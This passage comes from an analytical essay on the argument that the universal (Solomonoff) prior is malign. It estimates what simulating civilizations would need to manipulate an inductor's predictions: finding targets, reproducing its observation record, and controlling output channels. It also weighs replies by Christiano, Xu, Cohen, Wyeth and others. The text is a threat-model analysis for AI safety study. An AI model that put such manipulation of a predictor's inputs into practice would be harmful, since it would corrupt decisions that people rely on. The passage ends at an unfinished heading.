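If L is 1/2, the sum is 2e, and a mistake ten levels down changes the answer by about a thousandth of the mistake's size, so the manipulators can stop there and use a rough guess. If L is 2, the same mistake grows about a thousandfold on the way up, and simulating more levels doesn't help. Random play is useful in chess, which suggests that L is below 1 there. Nobody has measured L for the universal prior. It is probably small when the manipulators' universe is one of many influences on the inductor's history, and larger when the inductor has relied on the prior for a long time.

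Another commenter argued that the manipulators needn't simulate minds at all. Suppose several people must find the volume of a pyramid and each receives different measurements. Someone good at geometry can work out who has enough information to solve the problem, and what limits the others could put on the answer, without modelling anyone's thoughts. A civilization might similarly work out which universes are common, what their inhabitants want and how they would reason. The commenter admitted knowing of no proof that this is possible. The geometry example is also rather favourable to the argument, since the problem has one right answer and the solvers make no mistakes. A civilization surveying other universes would have to predict which conventions their inhabitants adopt, and those may not have a right answer.

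One commenter replied to the point about fast programs that people don't choose theories in physics for how quickly a computer can run them. An inductor might also reason abstractly about the universal prior without running any programs. It could then give weight to a universe whose program is short but too slow for it ever to finish. An inductor that runs programs under a step limit would still ignore that universe. The survey's yield therefore depends on how many inductors of each kind there are, which Xu's one-in-a-million guess would have to include, among other things.

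### Reflective oracles

The most mathematical reply to nostalgebraist uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult it.

A question names a machine, an input and a probability p, and asks whether the machine prints a 1 with a probability greater than p. If the true probability is above p, the oracle answers yes, and if it is below p, no. When the two are exactly equal, it may answer at random. (If a machine might run forever without printing anything, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible outputs.)

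The oracle sometimes has to answer at random to avoid a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to print a 1, and then does the opposite. A fixed yes or no would be wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the oracle has to answer this machine by tossing a fair coin. The machine then prints a 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

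With such an oracle, reasoners can hold consistent beliefs about one another without an endless regress. Cole Wyeth (who also wrote *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*) and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea closer to the universal prior. Its idealized agents start from a prior that favours simple universes and covers all the computable ones, and each agent treats itself as part of the universe it predicts. The agents can predict one another consistently, even though each prediction takes the others into account.

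These results show that a loop containing both manipulators and inductor can have a consistent solution, but not that the manipulators could feasibly find it. The oracle that Wyeth and colleagues use is computable only in the limit, like the predictions of the universal prior, so an ordinary computer can approximate it but can't determine how good the approximation is. A civilization could stop after a finite amount of work and use the approximation it had, but only without a guarantee of its accuracy.

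A critic in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post doubted that the solution would be of any use. The coin toss resolves the paradox by making the machine's behaviour unpredictable. The critic suspected that if manipulators based their message on a reflective oracle's answers about the inductor, the only consistent message might be random noise. And if they tried to do whatever the oracle predicted, many messages would be consistent and nothing would determine which one the oracle predicted.

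The commenter who had suggested the oracles replied that a solution needn't be noise. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, knowing which two conveys 99 bits. Players' choices in ordinary games often depend on one another and are still predictable. The critic accepted the point about games but asked for a formal model of the manipulators' situation, which nobody in the discussion produced.

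The fear of noise seems exaggerated for the kind of inductor Christiano describes. A machine that tries to defy its own prediction has to toss a coin, but manipulators have no reason to defy the inductor's prediction, because they want it to predict the message they send. Noise is more likely if the inductor tries to trust the message only when it is true, while the manipulators try to lie only when it is trusted, since each side then has to be unpredictable. Even then, the probabilities depend on what each side has to gain, and needn't be 50/50. The greater difficulty seems to be that there are several consistent messages, and the manipulators and the inductor could settle on different ones.

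### Finite, unbounded or wasted

If the manipulators can cut the loop, or if errors shrink from one level to the next, the survey takes a finite amount of work. The work on general theory is shared among all the targets, so the amount per target becomes negligible when there are enough of them. Finding each target still takes anywhere from about a thousand to a trillion detailed examinations, based on the figures in the table.

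If the manipulators need an exact solution to the whole loop, or a guarantee that their approximation is good enough, F has no upper limit. The entry condition then fails for any number of targets, because each target's share of an infinite cost is still infinite.

The civilization could also have enough resources for the survey and find nothing. If every inductor within reach ignores slow programs, n is zero and the resources used on the search are wasted. The civilization can limit this loss by deciding in advance when to give up. If suitable decisions made up one in 10^12 of the candidates, the chance of missing them all in 3 × 10^12 draws would be about 5%, so a civilization that has drawn that many without finding one has good reason to think they are rarer than that. It has no comparable test for the loop, because while running it, the civilization can't tell whether an approximation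 is about to settle or is still far from the answer.

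## What it costs to reproduce the inductor's observations

Once a manipulating civilization has found a decision worth influencing, it needs a copy of everything the inductor will have observed before that decision. A program keeps its weight in the universal prior only to the extent that it predicted the inductor's actual observations. Even a realistic simulation of a planet may be useless if its daily weather and election results differ from the ones the inductor observed.

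### How accurate the copy has to be

Let x be the record, which is N bits long. Suppose the intended model gives it a probability of P(x) and the manipulators' output gives it a probability of Q(x). When the inductor conditions on x, it multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to x. A weight ratio that started at r₀ therefore becomes

r = r₀ · Q(x)/P(x) = r₀ · 2^(−L), where L = log₂ P(x) − log₂ Q(x).

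L is the manipulators' excess log loss, in bits, on the record relative to the intended model. Each bit of excess loss halves the ratio of their weight to the intended model's. If the manipulators start with a lead of B bits, they fall behind when L exceeds B, so to stay ahead after N observed bits they must keep their average excess loss per bit below B/N.

Xu guesses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that an inductor making an important decision will condition on at least a megabyte of information, or 8 million bits. Suppose the lead is 40 bits, roughly the sum of Xu's highest guesses for choosing suitable inductors and choosing important decisions. The limit is then 40/8,000,000, or 5 millionths of a bit per observed bit.

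The manipulators could use up 40 bits by predicting every bit correctly but allowing a one in 290,000 chance that each prediction is wrong. A single error would then lose them another 18 bits. Or they could know all but 40 of the 8 million bits for certain and treat the other 40 as coin tosses. For each of these, they might write 0 in half of their remaining output channels, by weight, and 1 in the other half. Each observation eliminates the half that was wrong, so after 40 of them about a trillionth of the original weight is left.

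A longer record makes the requirement stricter, because the 40 bits have to cover all of it. Over a gigabyte, the manipulators can lose an average of only 5 billionths of a bit per bit of the record. They lose bits only where the intended model predicts better than they do. The readings of a good clock are easy to predict for years. Camera images are much harder, because the last digit of each pixel's brightness often depends on random heat in the sensor. If one bit per pixel is noise, a single million-pixel image contains a million bits that no general knowledge of the planet will supply. Text is easier to predict than images, but even if the manipulators know the language, period and author so well that they lose only one bit per character, they use up a 40-bit lead in 40 characters.

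These examples assume that the inductor's universe is deterministic, so the intended model predicts the noise and the text perfectly. In a universe with real chance, the intended model can't, and the requirement is looser.

### What a simulation can leave out

The usual estimates of the computation needed to simulate people come from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper on whether our descendants might simulate their ancestors. Bostrom put the computing power of a human brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, so generating what people see and hear adds almost nothing to the computation needed to simulate their brains.

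Bostrom roughly estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The brain figures above give 10^34 to 10^37, ten times as many, assuming 100 billion people who lived for 50 years each. The difference doesn't affect his argument, since he allows for an error of several orders of magnitude. He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, which means it could perform 10^36 operations in a millionth of a second.

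In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi imagines simulators who run short simulations containing only a predictor and its observations, with no other people and no planet. If the predictor needs about as much computing as a human brain, simulating ten years takes between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

Simulating matter in full detail is a much larger task. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that everything in the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Bostrom quotes another of Lloyd's results, that a kilogram of matter can perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. As a rough check, we can multiply this limit by 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and the 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang. The result is 2 × 10^121, which is reasonably close for a figure of this kind. The same limit applied to the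 Earth's mass over 4.5 billion years gives about 4 × 10^92 operations.

| What the manipulators reproduce | Rough cost | History they get |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor and its observations, for ten years | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^25 operations | Plausible |
| All human minds, with coarse surroundings | 10^33 to 10^36 operations | Plausible |
| The Earth in full physical detail | Up to 4 × 10^92 operations | Actual only if the starting state and everything arriving from space are exact |
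| The observable universe from the beginning | About 10^120 operations | Actual, if the laws and starting conditions are exact and leave nothing to chance |
| A planet rebuilt from real matter | 6 × 10^24 kilograms of matter, and as much time as the history takes | A new history, unless the copy is perfect |

The two largest computing figures are limits on what the matter itself could compute, so they are fair estimates only for an ideal quantum computer. If the inductor's universe obeys quantum mechanics and the manipulators' computers don't, an exact simulation could take vastly more operations. With the known general methods for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers, the number of operations grows exponentially with the number of particles.

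### Plausible and actual histories

Bostrom keeps his estimate low by leaving out whatever the simulated people won't notice. The inside of the Earth needs no microscopic structure. Distant stars can be little more than points of light. When someone looks through an electron microscope, the simulators can invent something that looks right. If they make a mistake, they can edit the memories of anyone who noticed or rerun the last few seconds.

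The manipulators want to match the record of an inductor outside the simulation, so methods that only fool the people inside it aren't enough. If the inductor's microscope showed one particular arrangement of atoms, an invented image would have the wrong pixels, even if it satisfied every scientist in the simulation. Editing memories doesn't help either, because the manipulators have no access to the inductor's memory.

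*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It argues that limits on computation and prediction would prevent a simulation run within our universe from mimicking even parts of it, and that it could at most imitate the physical laws. Such a simulation might produce a civilization very like ours, but it wouldn't reproduce the text of our newspapers.

An exact replay takes about 10^84 times as many operations as Bostrom's higher figure for simulating all human minds. If cost is proportional to computation, the exact replay needs about 279 more bits of weight to meet the entry condition rV > C, because 2^279 is roughly 10^84. A plausible history that misses more than 279 unpredictable bits (about 35 bytes) therefore loses more in weight than it saves in computation. If the inductor's universe is deterministic, simulations that use less computation are mostly a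 worse choice than the exact replay, though the manipulators may lack the resources to run it.

### Whether anyone could run an exact replay

*To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning*, a post addressed to researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no amount of intelligence makes an exact replay possible. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, tiny differences grow until they change everything, so a simulation that approximates any detail soon diverges from what really happened. If errors double every two days, an error in the twentieth decimal place grows to full size in about four and a half months, and each further decimal place delays this by less than a week.

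One reply was that chaos doesn't matter if the simulation is exact. Everything that could have affected an event lies in its past light cone, the region from which light could have reached it. The history of that region is a single computation, which a simulator with enough space can run. In the Game of Life, for example, inhabitants with enough space could build an exact simulation of their own past. The original poster was not convinced that there would ever be enough space, and thought that nobody would ever recover, to ten decimal places, the air temperature at one spot over the ocean at the moment the apple hit Newton's head.

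This example is about people who have to reconstruct their own past from the traces it left. The manipulators, by contrast, never measure the inductor's universe. They start from a short set of laws and starting conditions, which they can know exactly, and if the laws are digital, a digital computer can follow them without rounding. An exact replay is therefore still possible despite chaos, but chaos rules out the alternatives that take less computation, because almost any shortcut introduces an error that grows.

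The other obstacle is energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) used the physical link between information and energy to estimate what is needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. Every case required an impossible or astronomically large amount of energy or power. Vazza concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours, however advanced its technology.

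This is compatible with Bostrom's much lower figures, because his are for simulating brains and making up most of the physics, while Vazza's are for simulating the physics itself. Vazza also makes an exception for simulators in a universe with very different physical properties. Edge and Brown (2026), who published a commentary on the paper in the same journal, build on this exception in a blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one, but deny that this affects the basic premise of Bostrom's argument.

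Manipulators of the universal prior would normally live in a universe with different physics, since the simplest universes need not resemble ours. The Game of Life, for example, has an unlimited grid and no conservation of energy. Vazza's result does count against a home universe with the same laws as the inductor's, which is the case Wei Dai considered.

### Who pays for historical accidents

In a deterministic universe, the intended model needs no extra bits to specify historical accidents, because each mutation, storm and noisy pixel follows from the laws and starting conditions in its program. Manipulators can reduce L to zero only by replaying that history exactly. If they use an approximation, they have to guess the accidents, and each bit they guess adds to L.

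If the laws involve chance, or history branches as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the inductor's record may depend on K events, each with two equally likely outcomes. The intended model then needs K more bits to specify the right history, because the laws don't determine the outcomes. Manipulators who simulate the same laws and choose the outcomes at random also lose K bits. These losses cancel, so L is zero even though the manipulators don't know which history is the inductor's.

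Chance can make the manipulators' job much easier. A civilization whose universe contains chance could run one simulation, let random events decide how it goes, and write down the resulting record. Because the prior averages over everything that might have happened in the civilization's universe, this policy gives the manipulators the same weight ratio in every history the inductor's universe might have had.

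A civilization in a deterministic universe can't do this. To cover 2^K histories, it has to write out 2^K different records, and programs then need K bits to specify which one they read. That takes about a trillion simulations if K is 40, and 10^301 if K is 1,000. The civilization could instead cover fewer histories and gain more weight in each. But as Cohen pointed out to Christiano, manipulators who concentrate on a few worlds will probably miss any particular one. If they cover a thousandth of the histories, 99.9% of the inductors are unaffected.

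Random starting conditions have the same effect as random events. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists a simple inductor's universe as an advantage for Adversaria, which would have to run many more simulations to include a complex one. If the starting conditions contain k arbitrary bits, the intended model has to specify all k, and the manipulators have to spread their effort over up to 2^k candidates. Neither side gains weight from this, but the number of simulations may double with each additional bit.

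The meaning of Xu's one-megabyte estimate depends on the kind of universe the inductor inhabits. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* objected that the manipulators are competing with the true explanation of the data, which in an orderly universe is much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that he meant a megabyte after compression, so no shorter program would print the same data. If he is right, the intended model also needs about 8 million bits, most of which probably describe accidents. The manipulators can lose the same 8 million bits and still match it, and the limit of 5 millionths of a bit applies only to what they lose beyond that. If the commenter's orderly universe is also deterministic, the limit applies to every bit of the record.

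### When the manipulators' model is too vague

The losses cancel only if the manipulators give each history the same probability that the physics gives it. A rough model spreads its probability over histories that look reasonable but the physics would hardly ever produce. Entropy measures this spread, and is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one outcome. If the manipulators' model has N more bits of entropy than the real distribution, they lose N bits on average.

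A participant in a debate about trade between distant civilizations used this to argue that such trade would be very difficult. The question was whether humans who survived in other branches of history could pay an AI that had taken over the Earth to spare the people there. The survivors would have to work out which AIs had actually arisen, not just which ones seemed likely. If N bits of entropy remained unresolved, only about 2^(−N) of their payment would go to any one real AI. That is about a thousandth at 10 bits and about a trillionth at 40 bits.

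The participant compared the problem to a gas that started out compressed in the corner of a chamber and then spread. It's easy to write down an arrangement of molecules that looks like the gas today, but extremely hard to write down one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If the corner was an eighth of the chamber, each molecule's position took three fewer bits to specify at the start than it appears to take now, a difference of about 1.8 × 10^24 bits for a mole of gas. Starting the simulation ten minutes ago would hardly help, because the gas had already spread by then, so the simulator has to start nearly at the beginning.

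The same arithmetic applies to manipulators of the universal prior, whose influence over one chosen inductor halves with every bit they fail to resolve. They have an advantage over the traders because they need to match only the inductor's record, not the whole planet. Matching a record of 8 million bits would halve their influence at most 8 million times, since they could guess each bit by tossing a coin. But that is still enough to eliminate any lead in the published estimates, so the advantage matters only if the record is short or mostly predictable.

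### Inductors that cannot check

In his 2018 exchange with X4vier, Christiano thought that exact historical simulation was probably the hardest part of the manipulators' work. He conceded that the computation this requires could make the actual universal prior benign once it was conditioned on real data. This is a large concession, because the whole argument is about that prior, and the manipulators would have little weight left in it.

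Christiano added that it would not protect an agent that only reasons about the prior. Such an agent can't run the program for its own universe, so it is no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulated history is accurate. It sees the noise in its camera but can't tell whether the laws of physics would have produced exactly that noise. The noise is therefore equally surprising to the agent whether the agent is in the original universe or in a simulation. Its estimate of L is then close to zero, and the manipulators can use a simulation that needs few resources.

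An example from the debate about distant trade illustrates this. Suppose half of all civilizations keep control of their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a world where the AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should believe with probability 2/3 that it is in a simulation. It will later learn many particular facts, such as the strength of gravity and the name of its creator, but it should keep the same probability because it can't work out which of those facts are more likely in reality than in a simulation.

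The other side replied that a true user of the universal prior would change its mind, because programs that find the AI in an ordinary branch of history are simpler than programs that find a civilization in such a branch and then locate one of its simulations. Since the simulators could have run any of 2^N simulations, specifying the right one takes N more bits.

Each argument seems right about a different inductor. The N bits count in the universal prior itself, which takes account of what every program actually prints. An inductor that cannot work out what its own physics would print has to average over the possibilities, so it treats its world and a good imitation of it in nearly the same way. Manipulators may therefore need 10^120 operations or more per target for the ideal inductor and fewer than 10^36 for a realistic one. As with the survey, Christiano thought civilizations in the largest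 universes might manage even the larger computation.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests a defence based on the difference between plausible and actual histories. The inductor could use very precise historical data to choose the universal machine with which it measures program length. Manipulators who couldn't reproduce those data wouldn't know which version of the prior to target, so no civilization would get the large advantage of the anthropic update. Xu notes that this assumes both that precise histories are hard to simulate in every universe and that the civilizations competing for influence can't coordinate. The first assumption is doubtful because simulating them might be easy in a few very large universes, which is also why Christiano's concession may not matter.

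### Rebuilding the planet

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a comparison by Dai in which Adversaria makes full-scale physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can change the course of crucial events. These copies almost entirely replace computer simulation, and each requires no more resources than a planet. Vazza's limits on computation don't rule this out, because matter needs no extra energy to follow the laws of physics.

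If Predictoria is a planet like Earth, each copy takes about 6 × 10^24 kilograms of matter. The trillion copies that Dai imagines would have the mass of about three million suns. The manipulators would also have to supply convincing sunlight, starlight and cosmic rays, and wait for the history to unfold at its natural speed.

Dai makes both universes deterministic to simplify the argument, but this makes physical copying harder. A rebuilt planet will repeat Predictoria's history only if every particle starts in the right place and everything that arrives from space matches too. The manipulators would need to know Predictoria's exact state, and it is difficult to see how they could learn it without first running the exact simulation they were trying to avoid. They would also have to keep the nanobots out until just before the deviation, because in a chaotic atmosphere the nanobots' presence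 alone would eventually change the weather.

Physical copies work better if the shared laws involve chance. The manipulators can then build a young planet and let it develop, and its history will be drawn from the right distribution because the same laws determine the probabilities. They would still need a realistic selection of starting planets, and most copies might never produce an inductor.

### Using a simulation more than once

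Dai suggests that the manipulators stop a simulation some time after intervening in it and use the resources for a new one, based on a copy of Predictoria in which nobody has intervened. In a computer, they would keep one master simulation accurate, copy it shortly before each important decision, and change only the copy, so they wouldn't have to start again after every deviation.

Let H be the computation needed for the master simulation and s the computation needed for each altered copy. Influencing m decisions then takes H + ms, compared with about mH if the manipulators start from the beginning each time. If s is a millionth of H and m is 1,000, the computation per decision falls from H to about H/1,000. An exact replay of a whole universe also contains every inductor in that universe, so the manipulators can spread H over all of them. If they simulated the universe in full during the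 survey, they already have the records.

The simulators in Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* combine levels of fidelity in a similar way. They run one simulation of the entire Earth to get realistic people with realistic memories. When somebody starts doing something interesting, they make many short simulations of that person alone, then delete all but one and merge the remaining one back into the main simulation.

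Physical copies are much harder to reuse than copies in a computer, which can duplicate its memory. Duplicating a planet requires measuring it and building another, and a perfect copy of an unknown state is impossible under quantum mechanics. The manipulators could run many planets side by side from the start, but that would save no resources.

Dai concludes that by reusing their resources, the simulators can keep their combined weight from falling as Predictoria continues to observe nothing unusual. Wyeth replies in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that a full description of a simulated Predictoria must also say when the intervention happens. Important moments with short descriptions eventually become rare, so Predictoria should gradually learn that nobody is going to intervene. Wyeth thinks this learning would be very slow, and that fear of Adversaria could affect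 Predictoria for many years.

Manipulators can lose weight much faster than that when they target several decisions by the same inductor. Any simulation they save for a later decision has to predict the truth at the earlier ones, so its weight counts against their own lie. To give a lie a probability of 99%, they have to commit 99% of their remaining weight to it. They lose that 99%, or 6.6 bits, when the inductor observes the truth. A 40-bit lead is enough for six such lies if L is zero and they commit all their remaining weight to the last one. If they give each lie a probability of only about 50%, they lose one bit each time and can tell about 40. Reusing simulations reduces the computation needed for each attempt, but more computing power doesn't restore the weight that earlier lies used up.

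## What a readable output channel costs

A perfect copy of the inductor's record adds nothing to the manipulators' weight until some program prints it. A program that simulates their universe must also include a reading rule, which selects one feature of that universe and turns it into 0s and 1s. The manipulators cannot choose the rule, but they can write the record in places that short rules would read.

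### How short a reading rule can be

The 16-byte program in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses 2 bytes for its reading rule, which samples one cell of the Game of Life at a fixed interval. The rest of the estimate is rough. A friend of Xu's who writes very short programs as a hobby thinks the 6 bytes for the laws hold only about 4 bytes of information. Cutting those 6 bytes to 4 would multiply the program's weight by 65,536.

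Two bytes can specify 65,536 different rules. Choosing any cell in the eight-by-eight starting square takes 6 bits, which leaves 10 for the interval. The interval can still be enormous, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. A rule could also check whether a region contains a certain pattern, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even. A rule about human affairs would be far longer. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could easily control that channel, but it would have very little weight, because the program has to describe the Moon, iron, hours and a date.

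The 2-byte rule doesn't include a starting time, so if the program samples its cell every few steps, it prints an enormous number of bits before anyone evolves. A very long interval avoids this, because the civilization may already exist by the second reading. But the civilization must then wait that long between later bits. If the interval were four billion years, roughly the time life on Earth took to produce humans, a record of 8 million bits would take about 3 × 10^16 years to send.

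Adding a starting time to the rule makes transmission faster but reduces the weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, with noticing that references to very late times may be too complicated. How serious this is depends mainly on how long the civilization lasts. Suppose it appears after 10^60 steps and survives until 2 × 10^60. The number 2^200 falls in that period, and a program can specify it with 8 bits for the exponent and a few more for the operation. If the civilization survives for only a billionth of that time, specifying a moment when it exists usually takes about 30 more bits. A long-lived civilization can also resend the record at every round number it reaches.

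An instruction to begin when intelligent life appears would avoid having to specify a date, but Wyeth points out that a program containing a definition of intelligence could use that definition to find the inductor in the inductor's own universe, and wouldn't need Adversaria.

### Channels and the work they take

Christiano has suggested many places where a civilization might write its record. The table adds rough estimates of the work involved, assuming a universe like ours and a record of 8 million bits, the size Xu guesses for an important decision.

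| Channel | What the civilization does | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| A simple location, such as a cell that was alive at the start | Goes there and controls the spot for the whole transmission | A small volume, but possibly a very long time |
| The highest-energy events in the universe | Produces events more energetic than any in nature | From about 110 kilowatt-hours to the energy in tens of millions of suns |
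| Megastructures | Arranges star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern | 8 million clumps at one per bit, or one star in 12,500 in a galaxy of 100 billion |
| Vast numbers of cameras | Builds a quadrillion devices that hold the record | 10^14 kilograms at 100 grams each, about the mass of a rock 4 kilometres across |
| The most frequent pattern | Makes the record more common than any natural pattern | Depends on what the rule counts |

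The range for high-energy events is so wide because "event" could mean a single particle or a whole explosion, and the rules for the two might differ by only a few bits. The most energetic cosmic-ray particles ever detected carried about 50 joules each, so 8 million of them would need little more energy than a large electric car's battery holds. The accelerator would be much harder to provide, since each particle needs tens of millions of times the energy that our best machines can give a proton. If the rule counts whole explosions, the civilization has to outdo merging black holes. The first merger detected, in 2015, radiated about three suns' worth of mass as energy, so matching it 8 million times would take about 24 million suns.

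The most frequent pattern in most universes is probably empty space, and no civilization could make more copies of its record than there are empty regions. A rule that selects the most frequent pattern would have to exclude blank patterns, and perhaps crystals and other repetitive ones, which would make the rule longer.

Christiano also mentions changing how matter is distributed when the universe breaks apart, so that a program can read the record from the remains. He calls the machinery for controlling a channel "likely incredibly complex", but calls many channels "extremely cheap". Both could be true for a civilization with billions of years for the engineering. But it would never learn whether any of this had worked, and in Christiano's story it keeps transmitting indefinitely.

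In the Game of Life, where energy isn't a constraint, the civilization would mainly need time and enough control over the cells around its output cell to keep stray patterns from hitting it.

### Which channels to use

The civilization can rank channels by dividing each one's weight by the resources it requires. It should start with the highest ratio and stop when the next channel would require more resources than the extra share of the prediction is worth. A rule that is one bit longer has half the weight, so its channel is the better choice only if it requires less than half the resources.

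The simplest channel may therefore be one of the last worth controlling. Suppose it costs 100 units to control, and two others, with rules one and two bits longer, cost 1 unit each. If the simplest has a weight of 1, the others have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Using only those two gives the civilization 43% of the total weight for 2% of the total cost. It loses about 1.2 bits by leaving out the simplest channel, which hardly matters if it is far ahead of the intended model.

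Some channels conflict. A cell can't hold the record both for a rule that reads it directly and for one that flips every bit. In 2016 Christiano suggested choosing between conflicting channels at random, in proportion to their weights. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, random choice captures 5/9 of the total weight on average, while always choosing the heavier channel captures 2/3. He later agreed that a civilization that understood its situation well would do better to concentrate on the best set of channels.

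*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that a civilization might need only very small regions of space to get most of the available influence, because a rule's weight falls exponentially with its length. This is right if there are few usable channels of each length. But there are more rules at longer lengths, which can make up for their lower individual weights. The table assumes one usable channel at the shortest length and shows how many channels the civilization would need to capture 90% of the total weight.

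| Usable channels for each extra bit of length | Channels needed for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|
| The same number | 4 |
| 1.5 times as many | About 50 |
| 1.9 times as many | About 4 trillion |

Nobody has counted the channels that a civilization could control in any universe, so Xu's suggestion remains a possibility. In the last case, 90% might be the wrong target, because the first ten lengths would hold about 40% of the weight in fewer than 700 channels, and the civilization could ignore the other channels.

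The best channel also depends on the inductor. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's 2016 rule for ranking targets, which considers the weight each inductor's prior gives to the channel as well as to the universe. One inductor's programming language might make it easy to refer to a grid cell, and another's to energy. The manipulators could send each inductor's record through the channel simplest in that inductor's language.

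### Channels that start too early or run too fast

Many of the simplest rules for reading a universe's output start at the first moment of time, before anyone exists to control it. One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considered a program that prints every state of the Game of Life in order. By the time intelligent life appeared, the program would have printed more bits than could ever be read in our universe. Xu replied that the prior pairs every computable universe with every computable channel, so the complexity of the usable channels is what matters.

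A channel can also be too far away to influence. Xu notes that most of our universe is outside humanity's light cone, the region our signals can reach. Perhaps most of the simple ways to sample our universe read from places we can't affect.

Christiano replies that both problems also apply to the intended model. A program that reads a camera's location from the beginning of time prints nonsense for billions of years, so the inductor's first few observations eliminate it. The intended model therefore needs a starting time. Picking out one second in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits, unless something else in the program identifies the moment. The manipulators can arrange to be ready at a time with a short description, but the intended model's starting time can't be chosen that way.

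Christiano adds other ways for a channel to start late. A program might print nothing until a certain pattern appears, or until physical conditions occur that have never occurred naturally. The civilization could start the output by creating those conditions. He admits that a camera on the early Earth has the advantage of coming earlier in history. It also exists in a world with less going on, so a rule that looks for interesting structures has fewer to search through. He thinks these effects are tiny compared with the advantage of building something for a program to read.

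A channel can also be too fast, because a rule that reads a cell at every step gives the civilization only one step to prepare each bit. Xu answers that the manipulators can finish simulating the inductor's universe first, store the record and transmit it later at full speed. But they may still be physically unable to send a bit at every step. Players of the Game of Life often send signals with gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. Two gliders on the same path must be at least 14 steps apart to avoid interfering with each other, so a simple stream of gliders is too slow. If no other mechanism is fast enough, the civilization has to use a slower channel, and specifying the longer interval adds a few bits to the rule.

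### One simulation, many channels

As Christiano told X4vier in 2018, the manipulators can simulate the inductor once and broadcast the result on many channels. They then have to justify only the resources used to transmit on each additional channel. This could save a great deal of computation, since an exact replay might take 10^120 operations, while copying 8 million bits to a thousand channels takes only a few billion. The number of channels doesn't affect how accurate the record must be.

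Broadcasting doesn't help a civilization reach more inductors, because a program that prints one inductor's record can't also print another's from the same channel. If the manipulators want to influence a million predictions equally, each gets a millionth of their weight, a loss of 20 bits. Christiano considers the logarithm of the number of predictions fairly small. It is small compared with the hundreds of bits that the intended model may need to find a camera, but less so compared with the differences of 5 to 66 bits in the estimates below.

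### Inhabitants who cannot see the output

Cohen's main objection is that the manipulators can't learn which feature of their universe a program reads. He describes the program as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, does its calculations on work tapes, and writes its results on an output tape. The inhabitants exist on the work tapes. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on it can affect them, and they can't discover its contents by experiment.

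His example machine has two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states. Each tape shows a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible readings. With ten states, that makes 80 situations. In each situation the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits.

The inhabitants might know everything about their physics, including that the machine's seventh state organizes most of what happens in their world. They would still have no reason to think that that state writes most of the output, because the machine's output instructions are independent of its other instructions. A beacon in a special-looking place would be no more likely to affect the output than anything else. Cohen concludes that greater intelligence doesn't help, because nobody can guess an unknowable quantity better than its true probabilities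 allow.

He also thought that effective control might be very expensive. The manipulators' output matters only if their program already has a lot of weight, so suppose they assume that it does. The program is then probably one of the simplest that print the inductor's data. But if the data came from a simple spot in their world, a much simpler program without a civilization could probably print them too. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their world, which are likely to be the things they value most. They couldn't leave the attempt to a few enthusiasts at a remote site. Cohen imagined one person in a thousand caring about the universal prior, and doubted that the other 999 would let that person reshape their society.

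Part of this argument depends on the program having already printed something. Christiano is describing channels that haven't started, so the inhabitants have no past output from which to infer that the program reads something complex. Cohen replied that most simple machines would begin printing long before life evolved, which is why his later estimates include a penalty for a channel that hasn't yet printed. His example supports this, because a machine that has already encountered all 80 situations without printing must have an instruction to write nothing in each of them, so it will never print. A usable late channel would need more than the ten states in the example.

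Cohen later softened his position. The inhabitants know the output is simple relative to their world, so writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere makes that string more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them very imprecise control.

The manipulators might also get the encoding wrong. In one of Christiano's examples, they send high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. Cohen had argued that for every machine that writes a 1 there is an equally likely machine that writes a 0, so nobody could deliberately make the next bit a 1. Christiano replied that a program that swaps the two frequencies reverses the whole record, so its first bit is already wrong and the inductor eliminates it long before the deviation. A wrong guess about the encoding therefore reduces the manipulators' weight but can't push the inductor in the wrong direction.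 If there are only two equally likely encodings, the loss is one bit, and Christiano notes that a program reading a camera loses the same bit.

### The comparison with a camera

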